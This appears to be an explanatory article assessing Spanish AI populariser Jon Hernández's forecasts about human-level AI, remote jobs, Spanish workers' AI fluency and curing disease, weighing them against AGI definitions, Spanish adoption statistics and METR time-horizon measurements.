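# Jon Hernández's claims that artificial general intelligence is a few years away

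## Who Jon Hernández is and what a claim about AGI means

Jon Hernández is a Spanish YouTuber, speaker and author who explains artificial intelligence (AI) to a general audience in Spain and Latin America. He says AI will soon match people at much of the work they do now. That is close to a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, which would match people across most or all intellectual tasks. Researchers and companies disagree about exactly what counts as AGI, so a forecast of it means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

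### Career, audience and book

Hernández used to be a photographer. Morales (2026), in *Hay que tener más miedo a perder el empleo*, an interview for the Argentine news site Infobae, dates his turn to AI to 2023, when he came across an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called in the article for a worldwide halt to training the largest models. Hernández started reading about AI, opened a YouTube channel the same year, and sold all his cameras around 2024. He says the change was not voluntary, because he had meant to stay in photography and use AI to take work from other photographers.

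The channel now has more than 800,000 subscribers. Hadad's *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo* (2026), another Infobae article, reports that he also gives talks, advises companies on new technology, interviews researchers and business people on a podcast, and directs the master's course in AI at BIG School, a private Spanish business school. The school's *Plan de estudios Máster de inteligencia artificial* (2025) advertises results in three months and welcomes complete beginners. Hernández teaches 22 lessons on ChatGPT, 11 on Claude and 9 on Gemini, and introduces the units on language models and on agents. Most of this is training in how to use products, which fits his view, as reported by Morales, that studying why the technology works is a waste of time because it will work differently tomorrow.

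According to his publisher's press sheet for his first book, *La hostIA que viene* (2026), Hernández likes to call himself a normal person who saw early that AI would change society and decided to train in it. He doesn't claim to be a scientist. He sells courses and advice to people who want to keep up, so a forecast that untrained workers will soon be unemployable is good for his business. The forecast may still be right, but his commercial interest is a reason to want evidence beyond his confidence.

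Planeta published the book on 27 May 2026. The title, roughly "the wallop that's coming", plays on *hostia*, a coarse Spanish word for a hard blow, and IA, the Spanish initials for AI. Morales describes it as a book about what will happen on the day an AI refuses to obey. Planeta's summary focuses on more immediate changes, such as AI already replacing jobs, and on a world that will be unrecognisable in just a few years. In August 2026, the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE interviewed Hernández for *'La hostIA que viene', obsolescencia programada y nanomáquinas en la sangre*, and the programme notes presented the book as one about the labour market, creativity, education and daily life. The "few years" in Planeta's summary is not a date for AGI, because the sentence is marketing and "unrecognisable" does not describe a level of ability.

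*YouTube Content Creators and AI Imaginaries* (Padilla, 2026) examines how Spanish-language YouTube videos explain AI. Padilla collected 60,603 videos from January 2023 to January 2025, narrowed them to Spanish ones whose titles ask what AI is, and analysed the captions of the 31 with more than 10,000 views. The creators kept comparing AI with human intelligence and seldom explained how it works. Six of the 31 videos raised the idea of a machine uprising. Padilla attributes this partly to YouTube, which rewards watch time and has no editors to check claims before publication. The sample is small and Padilla withheld the channel names, so the study is not evidence about Hernández himself. It does describe the setting in which he publishes, where a creator can say that AI reasons "like a human" without specifying what kind of person or task they mean.

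### Two definitions of AGI

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, answers those questions in economic terms. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is demanding in some respects, because the system has to work largely on its own and do better than people, while other definitions require only that it equal them. The wording is loose in other respects. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024), an explainer for IBM, reviews objections that researchers at Google DeepMind, a rival laboratory, raised in 2023. The definition leaves out abilities with no clear price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. It doesn't specify whether physical labour counts, although OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 suggests that it does not. It also seems to make AGI depend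 on deployment, which leaves it unclear whether a system can "outperform" the people in a profession if the law keeps it out of that profession.

*Levels of AGI*, the paper by the DeepMind researchers, grades systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. The grade depends on how well a system performs across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the top tenth of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the top hundredth. A "superhuman" system beats everyone. The scale measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone deploys it.

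ChatGPT, as it stood in 2023, counted as AGI under one definition but not the other. The DeepMind researchers placed it on the first level of their scale, as an emerging AGI, so by their definition a modest form of AGI already existed. It was far from meeting OpenAI's definition, because it only answered questions put to it and outperformed people at very little of the work that employers pay for. Two people could therefore have agreed on every fact about ChatGPT in 2023 and still disagreed about whether AGI had arrived or was years away. The two definitions differ less at higher levels of DeepMind's scale, but they still differ. A later version of ChatGPT that equalled the median professional at most desk tasks would be a competent AGI once it passed the tests, but it would not meet OpenAI's definition if it needed a person to set up and check each piece of work.

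Real forecasts differ for the same reason. Bergmann and Downie cite the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argue that large language models already are AGI because they can handle so many subjects and tasks. Bergmann and Downie also cite an October 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. The survey predates most of what AI can do now, so 2047 is a poor guide to current opinion. Still, much of the gap between the two views comes from whether AGI has to handle many tasks or outperform humans at all of them.

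A claim about superintelligence goes further still, because superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people in almost every field. A system that was only as able as an ordinary person in every field would be AGI but not superintelligence.

An agent is an AI system that uses software tools and carries out a task in many steps without a person dictating each one. Agents are relevant to the "highly autonomous" part of OpenAI's definition, and Hernández told Morales that they truly began in December 2025, when models started using tools. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to measure and compare systems. The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed one for AGI itself, with five tasks: understand a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols.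 The cooking task requires physical skill, which the DeepMind scale leaves out.

Under these definitions, some of Hernández's broadest statements are not AGI forecasts. In *El futuro no será de quien más sepa de inteligencia artificial*, an interview that the Basque research centre Tecnalia published on 29 September 2026, he declined to say that many abilities will stay exclusively human forever. He said that each time people draw a red line, AI eats its way past it. This is a fairly strong claim about the direction of progress, but it includes no threshold or year, so nobody could check it later.

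### Capability, adoption and job loss

Many of his forecasts are about employment, where three claims are easily confused: that AI can do a job (capability), that employers use it for that job (adoption), and that people lose the job.

Hernández himself distinguishes AI's capability from its adoption. Genbeta's *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), an article on a Spanish technology site, reports that he argued on Uri Sabat's podcast that AI advances quickly but companies adopt it slowly. He compared this to companies that still don't use Excel and delivery drivers who still ask for a signature on paper instead of using a handheld device. He blamed cost, company culture, or a boss who is "a dinosaur".

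In a company that still prints its delivery notes, an accounts clerk types each one into the ledger. An AI model can already do the core of this job by reading a photograph of the note, matching it to the order and entering the amount. But the company hasn't adopted the software, so the clerk carries on as before. Even if the company buys it, nobody can predict what will happen to the clerk just from knowing that the software works. The clerk might spend the freed hours on disputed deliveries and late payers. The company might also dismiss the clerk, or keep the clerk until retirement and not hire a replacement, which would eliminate the job without a dismissal.

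Daza-Ramirez (2026), in the Spanish human-resources magazine article *Automatizar la parte equivocada de un puesto sale caro*, argues that automating a task can raise the value of a job, lower it, or cut off the training of junior staff. Any of these could happen to the clerk. If software takes over the typing, the clerk is left with judging disputes and is worth more. If the software settles the disputes and leaves only routine checking, the company can hire someone cheaper. And once there is no typing left, a beginner has no easy way to learn the ledger.

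The distinction also helps explain two things Hernández has said about bosses that seem to contradict each other. On Sabat's podcast, as Genbeta quotes him, he told workers that they are lucky if their boss knows less about AI than they do: "If your boss knew what I know, he would already have replaced you." But he told Morales that workers are more likely to lose their jobs because their boss is an AI denier than because their boss favours AI. Both may be true at different times. A boss who ignores AI won't replace anyone with it this year, but if rivals then become faster and cheaper, the company loses customers and lays people off later. Hernández does expect the layoffs to fall on companies that failed to apply AI. The podcast remark also assumes that AI can already do the listener's whole job, and that the boss will replace the listener as soon as he finds out. The first assumption will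 hold for only some jobs, and the clerk's example gives reason to doubt the second.

He also argues that adoption is only a matter of time, and he compares it to the spread of the printing press. He says the cities that adopted the press first grew 60% faster than the rest, a figure that Morales traces to the economist Jeremiah Dittmar, and that every city eventually had one. This is a reasonable argument for moving early but a weaker argument about speed, since Dittmar measured that growth over the century from 1500 to 1600.

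A forecast about jobs, including Hernández's forecast about remote jobs, doesn't give a date for AGI, because software far short of AGI can eliminate a job that consists of one repetitive task, and a company can keep employing people for years after a machine could do their work.

### The limits of the record

Hernández makes most of his forecasts in long conversations in Spanish. Genbeta's article based on Sabat's podcast links to a point more than two hours into the video and quotes a handful of sentences. Much of the public record consists of articles like Genbeta's, whose headlines are their least reliable part.

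The Genbeta headline puts quotation marks around a paraphrase of Hernández's claim that within two years fluent use of AI will determine who keeps a job. The article quotes him in harsher words, that in two years anyone who isn't fluent in AI "will be out of the labour market". The headline also omits that he was speaking only of Spain and that he exempts work not done at a computer, both of which the article reports.

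A worse case is *Jon Hernández, experto en IA* (2026), from the Argentine news site El Destape. Its headline presents him as predicting that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred. The full quotation, further down, shows him passing on what "very important scientists" say. He may well agree with them, but he was repeating their forecast, so a count of his own predictions based on headlines would wrongly include it.

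Missing dates also make it hard to tell whether his views changed between 2023 and 2026. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, quotes him from the podcast *Roca Project* without saying when the episode came out. In it he says the biggest mistake people make is using ChatGPT to look things up as if it were Google, because AI systems sometimes invent facts. Yet in the Tecnalia interview of September 2026 he praises AI for researching a topic, reading dozens of sources and preparing a report to base a decision on. He may have changed his mind as the models improved, or he may see a quick question and a long research task as different things. Without a date for the podcast, readers can't tell which.

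The two interviews are also easy to mistake for one because the podcasts have similar names. Sabat's podcast is called *La fórmula del éxito*, and Hadad's article draws on Infobae's *La Fórmula Podcast*.

Translation into English can also mislead. Spanish reports often call Hernández a *divulgador*, or populariser, but their headlines tend to use *experto*. An English version that keeps only "expert" gives him a standing he doesn't claim. His phrase *fuera del mercado laboral* literally means "out of the labour market", which to an English-speaking economist means neither working nor looking for work. He probably means something closer to "unemployable", since Genbeta explains that people who can't use AI will have a hard time getting hired.

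## How soon he expects human-level AI

No sourced statement by Jon Hernández gives a year for AGI or superintelligence, or his own definition of either. He may have named a year in one of his YouTube videos, but attributing an AGI date to him would require citing the video and timestamp.

Interviewers have mostly asked Hernández about things other than when human-level AI will arrive. Hadad asked why people who lead the development of AI had begun to voice distrust of it. Hernández answered that the worry was old, and that in 2023 his channel was already reporting on scientists who thought the work was going too fast and could lead to problems. This is some evidence of how he framed AI at the start, but it doesn't show how soon he expected AGI. When Morales asked what had surprised him most since then, he chose the arrival of agents, which had already happened. RTVE's notes on his August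 2026 radio interview contain no forecast.

The deadlines he gives don't point to a single date for AGI, probably because they are about three different things. He has said that AI will be able to do any remote job within about a year. Genbeta reports that he told Uri Sabat's podcast that workers in Spain have two years to become fluent in AI, and El Destape quotes him as expecting cures for all diseases in ten years. If each of these stood for AGI, he would be predicting it for 2026, 2028 and 2036. Only the forecast about remote work describes anything like human-level AI, and its deadline has almost passed.

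### The one-year forecast

Hernández made this forecast in an interview with the Spanish newspaper *20minutos*. He said that "any computer job" will be replaceable by AI in 2026, and that in about a year AI "will be able to replace any remote job" with the same quality as a human. El Cronista reported the interview in a separate article from the one about ChatGPT and Google.

The claim about remote jobs is the narrower of the two. A hospital receptionist works at a computer but also has to deal with whoever walks in, and an architect draws on a screen but also visits the building site, so neither job is fully remote. The claim about remote jobs is also easier to test, because everything a remote worker contributes already reaches the employer through a screen or a phone line, and so AI's lack of a body wouldn't explain a failure to do the job.

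The deadline runs from the day of the interview, which El Cronista doesn't give. Hernández spoke of 2026 as still to come and of a wait of about a year, so he was almost certainly speaking in 2025. His year therefore ends sometime in 2026, depending on the month of the interview. The deadline for his statement about computer jobs is 31 December 2026 whatever the month. He might have spoken in the first days of January 2026, but then he would more naturally have said "this year", and the deadline would move by only a few weeks. The most generous deadline is therefore around the end of 2026.

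In both sentences the Spanish verb is *podrá*, "will be able to". Hernández was predicting that AI would have the ability, so a year without mass layoffs would not prove him wrong. English reports that use "could replace" can make his prediction sound less certain, because "could" may mean only "might".

He was less firm about the jobs themselves. El Cronista also quotes him as saying that in less than a year "we could see" (*podríamos ver*) the disappearance of work that people now do from home, such as customer service, technical support, content writing and even administrative tasks. Because he said only that this could happen, the prediction would be very hard to prove wrong, even if all those jobs still existed a year later. He called the transition inevitable if AI can do the work faster and without errors, but he set no date for it. "Without errors" is a stricter standard than human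 quality, since people make mistakes at work.

### Why "any" brings the forecast close to AGI

Bergmann and Downie define AGI as covering any cognitive task, and remote jobs require a large share of those tasks. People work remotely as programmers, translators, tax lawyers, therapists, statisticians, fundraisers and managers. To replace any of them at human quality, AI would have to run a project for months, pick up a new employer's unwritten habits, notice when an instruction makes no sense and calm an angry client on a video call, as well as produce good text and code. If AI could do all of that, little intellectual work would still require a person.

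Hernández's forecast is not quite a forecast of AGI. He said "AI", which could mean many separate products that each do one job, with no single system being general. His forecast also required only the same quality as a human, while OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people. El Cronista's article doesn't mention AGI, so a writer who reports "Hernández predicted AGI for 2026" has added the term. Still, if his prediction came true in full, it would persuade many people that AGI had arrived.

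It is less clear how literally he meant "any", because he qualified it. He conceded that at the time AI could not do anybody's job. In the same El Cronista article, he explained that AI already handles repetitive tasks, answers queries, writes texts and analyses data at least as accurately as people do. These claims can both be true because a job also includes responsibility for making its tasks fit together, so AI can be good at most of the tasks and still need a person to coordinate them. In effect, he forecast that AI would take over that coordination within about a year.

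He also said he would think twice about leaving his children with a robot nanny. His remark is only about trust, but El Cronista presents it as an example of work that AI might never do as a person does, or that many people would never trust it to do. Looking after small children isn't an exception to his forecast, because it can't be done remotely.

His advice to workers is harder to reconcile with his claim that AI will soon do "any" remote job as well as a human. He told them to concentrate on skills that AI "still can't replicate", and named creativity, empathy and the solving of complex problems. Many remote jobs depend mainly on these skills. A therapist who sees patients by video relies on empathy, and a senior software engineer solves complex problems. If the claim were literally true, these skills would protect a remote worker for only about a year, which is hardly long enough to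 retrain. It seems more likely that he used "any" partly for emphasis, and had in mind the routine jobs on his list, than that he wanted people to leave computer work altogether. Creativity and complex problem-solving would be an odd way to describe the alternatives to computer work. He expected interns to be affected first, because companies give them the simplest tasks.

### Testing the forecast

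The benchmark closest to his wording is the Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compared the AI's work on each project with what a human professional had delivered, and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The best agent at launch passed on 2.5% of the projects.

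That score shows where AI stood around the time of the interview, but it is more than a year old and is no guide to the far more capable agents of late 2026. Hernández was right that AI could not yet do people's jobs. To be right about "any" as well, he needed AI to go from completing about one project in 40 to completing practically all of them in roughly a year. Even a perfect score would not cover all work, because freelance projects come with a written brief and a defined deliverable, and many jobs have neither.

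In a more recent but informal account of AI at work, Genbeta wrote in November 2026 that opening ChatGPT is no longer enough. Users have to pick the right task, supply the data and review the output, and spotting a wrong answer matters as much as getting one in seconds. This is practical advice, not a measurement, but it describes a person working with AI. If AI could do any computer job at human quality, it would need no more of this attention than a competent colleague does.

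Hernández could answer that AI already has the ability and employers have been slow to use it. Given slow adoption, the fact that people still work remotely is not evidence for or against his forecast. Someone would have to show AI doing whole jobs, including the hard ones, to confirm it.

### Why reliability matters so much

AI can be better than most people at a task and still be a poor replacement for a worker if nobody knows when it will fail. Genbeta points out that ChatGPT carries a notice saying it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. If an employer hands a job to AI and stops checking the output, those mistakes go uncorrected, and small ones add up over a long task.

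Suppose a small shop pays a remote worker to move its catalogue to a new website, and that this takes 20 steps, such as exporting the product list, matching the photographs, converting the prices and setting the tax rates. An agent does each step correctly 95% of the time. If a mistake at one step makes mistakes at other steps neither more nor less likely, and nobody corrects anything, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times:

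0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Only about 36% of catalogues would have no mistakes, even though the agent looks excellent at every step. To produce nine error-free catalogues out of ten, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

Agents can check their work, and good ones do. After setting the tax rates, the agent can place a test order and see whether the total is right. If it catches and repairs four out of every five mistakes, its error rate per step drops from 5% to 1%, and the share of flawless catalogues rises from 36% to 82%. If it catches nine out of ten, the share is about 90%. Few people do 20 things in a row correctly at the first attempt either, so they reread, test and fix their work. The 36% assumes an agent that does no checking, so it is not an estimate of how real agents perform.

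Checking works only if the agent can recognise its mistakes. A test order exposes a wrong tax rate because the total is wrong. But an agent that confuses two shoes when matching photographs may confuse them again when it checks. Mistakes can also cluster in a way that helps the agent. If most of them fall on a few badly documented catalogues, the share of catalogues without mistakes is higher than 36%.

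### Any job, or many jobs

Taken literally, the forecast has very probably failed. Because it covers "any" remote job, a single one that AI can't do at human quality is enough to refute it. Neither a high score on freelance projects nor a list of impressive tasks could show that AI meets that standard. This judgment rests more on how much the literal forecast demands than on any measurement from late 2026.

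The error in Hernández's forecast may turn out to be small. Predicting one year when the answer is three is a much smaller mistake than being wrong by decades. Hernández told Morales that agents truly arrived only in December 2025, around or after the time he made the forecast, so the technology has moved in the direction he expected.

The looser version, that AI would be able to do *many* remote jobs by the end of 2026, is much more plausible. It is still a significant claim, because Hernández started from the view that AI could do nobody's job. The work he listed suits AI well. A customer-service enquiry may take four steps instead of 20, and an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get all four right about 81% of the time, even without checking its work. It can pass difficult cases to a person, so an employer could answer the same number of enquiries with far fewer staff,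 although AI would still not be doing any one person's whole job.

AI can probably now do most of the work in some routine remote jobs as well as people can, as he expected. But nobody can properly score the looser version of his forecast, because "many" doesn't specify a number. The looser version is also no longer a forecast of anything close to AGI. The original was bold because it covered both call centre work and legal work, and a system can answer enquiries as well as call centre staff without being able to do a lawyer's job.

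## His forecasts of late 2026 for workers and for science

Hernández had predicted that AI would master remote work within a year. By the autumn of 2026, that year was nearly over, and the press was reporting new forecasts from him with longer deadlines. He said that workers in Spain had two years to become fluent in AI and that medicine would cure every disease within ten years.

### Two years for workers in Spain

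On Uri Sabat's podcast, Hernández predicted that in two years anyone in Spain who isn't fluent in AI "will be out of the labour market". He added that it might happen even sooner in other places. Genbeta reported the remark on 9 November 2026 without dating the episode, so the two years end in November 2028 at the latest.

Hernández uses *estará* ("will be") without hedging, but "fluent" is vague. He calls it a mistake to use ChatGPT like a search engine, and Tecnalia headlined its interview with him with the idea that the future belongs to whoever directs AI best. Fluency probably means giving AI work to do and judging the result. But he sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether someone who drafts emails with ChatGPT every morning counts, and anyone who loses a job in 2028 could be called not fluent after the fact.

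Genbeta also gives a milder version of the forecast, in which people who can't use AI will struggle to get hired for computer work. For example, a 58-year-old accountant on a permanent contract could keep working for years without using AI, while a 25-year-old applicant who can't use it gets no interviews. That outcome would fit the milder forecast but contradict the literal one.

Hernández thinks workers have two years to catch up because employers are slow to adopt AI. He blames obstacles such as cost, company culture and managers, but Genbeta reports no reason from him why these should disappear by 2028. One of his own comparisons suggests they may not. He says some companies still don't use Excel, which Microsoft released in 1985. If he is right, people have kept jobs at such companies for four decades.

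Another expert had already set a similar deadline in Infobae's *Ignorar la IA podria costar el empleo y la supervivencia profesional* (2025), saying he was sure that professionals who use AI would replace those who don't within two or three years. That forecast is easier to defend because it requires only that some workers lose out to others. It also reveals an assumption behind Hernández's forecast, that employers in 2028 will still want people who can work with AI.

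### How many Spanish companies use AI

Spain's national statistics institute, INE, published the newest official figures on 22 October in its *Encuesta sobre el uso de TIC y del comercio electrónico* (2026). In the first quarter of 2026, 33.6% of companies with ten or more employees used AI. The share was 38.2% in services, 29.1% in industry and 22.6% in construction. So Hernández is right that most Spanish companies have yet to adopt AI.

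He is also right that this can change fast. Qué!'s *El 11,4% de las empresas españolas ya utiliza inteligencia artificial* (2026) gives the share for 2024 as 11.4%, so it roughly tripled in two years. The comparison is approximate because INE switched to a new classification of industries in 2026, but that is unlikely to explain much of so large a rise.

If the share rises by another 22 percentage points in the next two years, it will reach about 56% in early 2028. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A logistic curve, which has that S shape, gives about 67% when drawn through the same two figures. Either way, roughly 33% to 44% of these companies would still not be using AI some months before Hernández's deadline, and they would have little reason to reject a bookkeeper who can't use it. Two data points are a weak basis for a projection, and better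 agents could speed up adoption. Still, adoption would have to grow much faster than it has recently for his literal forecast to come true.

A company counts as a user even if only one department uses AI, which makes the 33.6% figure look too high as a guide to ordinary jobs. But El Plural's *Una de cada tres empresas españolas ya utiliza inteligencia artificial* (2026) points to a gap in AI use between large and small businesses, and large ones employ more people each, so the share of employees who work for an AI-using company is probably above 33.6%. The figure excludes the smallest businesses. INE (2025) found that 13.4% of companies with fewer than ten employees used AI, up 5.9 points in a year.

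Many people in Spain have started using AI without their employers. INE's *Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación* (2026), a household survey, found that 54.8% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the previous three months, up 16.9 percentage points from 2025. INE's *TIC en los hogares 2026* (2026) reports that 27.6% used it for work, but that is a share of the whole age group, including students and pensioners. If about three in five people in the age group have a job, roughly 46% of workers use generative AI for work.

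That leaves more than half who don't, though some of them don't need to, because Hernández exempts jobs done without a computer. Only 68.6% of employees in companies with ten or more staff have internet access for their work. Those who do work at a computer could still learn to use AI, and if nearly all of them do by 2028, his forecast will apply to hardly anyone. It will then have worked as a warning without anybody being shut out.

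### A century of science in ten years

Hernández's forecasts about science come from an article that El Destape published on 4 November 2026, which doesn't name the original interview. The headline presents the claim that science will advance more in the next ten years than in the previous hundred as his own, but in the full quotation he credits it to "very important scientists". He agrees with them up to a point, saying the idea isn't so outrageous given recent advances. He recalls that a hundred years ago doctors lobotomised people they thought mentally ill, though surgeons began doing lobotomies in the 1930s, about ten years later than he suggests.

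Hernández doesn't name the scientists. The most likely source for the hundred years is Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who trained as a biophysicist. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. If Hernández had this in mind, he broadened the prediction to science in general and counted from now, rather than from when very powerful AI exists, as Amodei did.

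The forecast about disease resembles one by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI. In April 2025 Hassabis told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that the end of disease was within reach, maybe within the next decade or so. Hernández omits the "maybe" and credits nobody when he says, "In ten years we cure all diseases." These origins are probable, since the numbers and subjects match and both statements were widely reported, but Hernández could have picked up the ideas second-hand.

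Redacción Médica's *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) reports a new promise from Amodei, that AI will cure cancer in under ten years, and describes scientists as unimpressed. The article appeared eight days after El Destape's, so Hernández can't have taken his forecast from it. In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, Amodei had said only that AI would help to cure cancer, and had given no date. Hassabis was more cautious there about science than about programming or mathematics. He explained that a program or a proof can be checked immediately, but a new chemical compound may have to be tested by experiment, which takes longer.

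### What curing every disease would take

Right after saying that all diseases will be cured, Hernández says he doesn't know whether we will prevent them from developing, "but at least cure them, treat them". Treating a disease doesn't always cure it. Doctors can treat HIV so well that patients live about as long as other people, but the virus comes back if patients stop taking the drugs. Medicine has already met his standard for many diseases if treatment is enough, but it is very far from meeting it if he means cures, because most of the thousands of rare diseases have no approved treatment.

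For each disease, researchers have to find out what goes wrong in the body, design something that corrects it, and test it in the laboratory and usually in animals. They then have to test it in people, in what the US Food and Drug Administration describes as three phases. Phase 1 tests safety in a few dozen volunteers and takes several months. Phase 2 tests up to several hundred patients for signs that the drug works, and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 involves hundreds or thousands of patients and takes one to four years. The regulator then takes up to about a year to review the results.

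Take a slow disease, where the trials run to the long end of those ranges:

0.5 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 7.5 years

Patients could have the drug by November 2036 only if it entered human trials by about May 2029 and worked. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. If this one failed at the end of phase 2, in late 2031, and a replacement entered human trials the same day, patients would get the replacement in 2039.

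AI could shorten the stages before clinical trials. GDA's *Descubrir y diseñar nuevos fármacos en meses en vez de años*, from an alliance of Latin American newspapers, presents discovering and designing drugs in months instead of years as AI's great revolution in health. AI might also choose better candidates, so fewer fail, and find suitable patients sooner. El Destape adds that Hernández expects AI to speed up the trials themselves. But a trial of whether a drug keeps dementia from getting worse over three years has to run for three years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a change in the blood or on a scan.

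Amodei's essay answers this well by arguing that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so detecting any benefit takes many patients and a long time. A large effect shows up quickly. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against Covid-19 went from its first human trial in April 2020 to authorisation in Britain that December. It had advantages that most drugs lack, including enormous funding and a disease so common that the researchers soon had enough cases to compare. The argument is therefore strongest for infections and fast-growing cancers, and weakest for diseases that are rare or progress slowly.

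Hernández's forecast that all diseases will be cured within ten years is very improbable, because it includes even the slowest and rarest ones. Ten years could be enough to cure a number of major diseases, particularly if AI becomes much better at biology than people are.

### How the forecasts differ

| Forecast | Deadline | What he says will happen | How firmly he says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote jobs (El Cronista) | Around the end of 2026 | AI will be able to do any remote job as well as a person | Flatly about AI's ability; he says only that jobs "could" disappear |
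| Workers (Genbeta) | November 2028 at the latest | People who aren't fluent in AI will be out of the labour market | Flatly, but only for Spain and for computer work |
| Disease (El Destape) | November 2036 at the latest | Medicine will cure all diseases | Flatly, then softened to "treat them" |
| Science (El Destape) | November 2036 at the latest | Science will advance more than in the past hundred years | As the view of important scientists, which he finds believable |

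The forecast about workers also covers more people than the one about remote jobs. In Spanish companies with ten or more staff, 19.6% of employees telework regularly, for an average of 2.4 days a week, according to INE. More than three times as many have internet access for their work.

Hernández first said that AI would be able to replace any remote worker in about a year, and later that workers who master AI would still have a place in two years. The second forecast looks like a retreat from the first, but there is little sign in his other interviews from that autumn that he had changed his mind about AI. He told Morales in October that "nobody is safe", not even people of 60, and that young people who had studied programming on their elders' advice were right to feel cheated. His forecast about disease is bolder than anything he said about office work.

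He may have been answering different questions. How soon AI can do a job is a separate question from how long a worker has to adapt, and a question about medicine would naturally get a longer deadline than either. This is hard to confirm because neither El Cronista nor Genbeta prints the question he was asked, but his forecasts do show some continuity. In the earlier interview he warned that anyone who didn't adapt quickly "runs the risk" of being left out. When he later spoke to Sabat, he presented that outcome as certain and gave a date for it.

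Or he may now talk about adoption because he believes the capability has arrived. He said on Sabat's podcast that a better-informed boss would already have replaced the listener, which suggests he believes this. He also told Morales that he built his own agents in January and February 2026, so he had been using the new tools for months. In the earlier interview he thought some remote jobs could disappear in less than a year, but in 2026 he was explaining why employers hesitate.

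The best reading combines the last two explanations. Hernández seems as confident as ever about AI but less confident about how quickly companies will adopt it, and he was probably also answering a question about workers. This leaves a tension in his advice, because if AI can already do a remote job from start to finish, being fluent in AI protects the worker only until the employer uses it to do the whole job. Hadad reports that Hernández said on Infobae's podcast in November 2026 that the days of repetitive work are numbered and that people must find new ways to add value. That claim is narrower than the one about "any remote job", and it has no deadline.

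Hernández is not known to have retracted or defended the forecast about remote jobs. His remark about the boss comes closest to a defence, but he made it to urge people to learn and didn't mention the earlier deadline.

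## The evidence he cites: new models and experts' statements

Hernández gives deadlines more often than reasons for them. Genbeta calls his two-year deadline for Spanish workers a personal forecast. Still, in his interviews he bases his case for fast progress on three premises: AI is improving faster than people expect, the past year's products were a leap, and scientists have warned about the speed since 2023.

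### A pace nobody expected

Hernández says in El Cronista's *Jon Hernández sobre el futuro laboral* that AI "is advancing at a pace that nobody expected". People who make such remarks usually argue that progress is exponential: it multiplies by the same factor in each period, while people tend to expect it to add the same amount. There is no record of Hernández citing a figure for the pace, but the best-known measurements come from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models.

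To measure a model's "time horizon", METR gives an agent more than a hundred software tasks, records how long human experts need for each, and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is therefore as likely to fail as to succeed at a task that takes an expert 12 hours, though the agent may finish or fail much sooner.

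In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, gives METR's fit as of October 2026 as a doubling about every 129 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. The difference between seven months and roughly four is large after two years:

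Doubling every seven months: 2^(24/7) ≈ 11 times

Doubling every four months: 2^(24/4) = 64 times

An agent that starts with a one-hour horizon would reach 11 hours at the slower rate and 64 hours, or eight working days, at the faster rate. Someone who saw the horizon rise from half an hour to an hour over the past four months, and who expected another half hour every four months, would predict four hours.

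Even specialists have underestimated AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster describes a median guess of 24 hours for AI's time horizon at the end of 2026, with 40 hours as a high outcome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. If the horizon doubled every four months from there, it would be about 68 hours by December.

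That last figure is an extrapolation, and the measurements are weakest for long tasks. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update to the measure, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, the previous model, was 2.3 times the estimate. Metavert adds that METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours and lowered the figure after correcting a statistical mistake, and that several newer models have no published horizon.

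The trend could also slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of the computing budget. Companies can quickly multiply the computing they use for a method while it is a small part of the budget, but not once it is a large part. The post still gives a median estimate of about three years until AGI, based on the current pace. Hernández has not published a calculation of this kind.

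A more basic objection is that completing longer software tasks doesn't show competence at every job. METR's tasks have clear goals, unlike much office work. Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. PulseAugur's *AI's autonomous task completion time horizon doubles every 7 months*, a machine-written summary of a METR analysis, reports much shorter horizons for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning, though both were growing at similar rates. If the horizon for one kind of work is a 64th of the horizon for another, and both double every four months, the first trails the second by two years.

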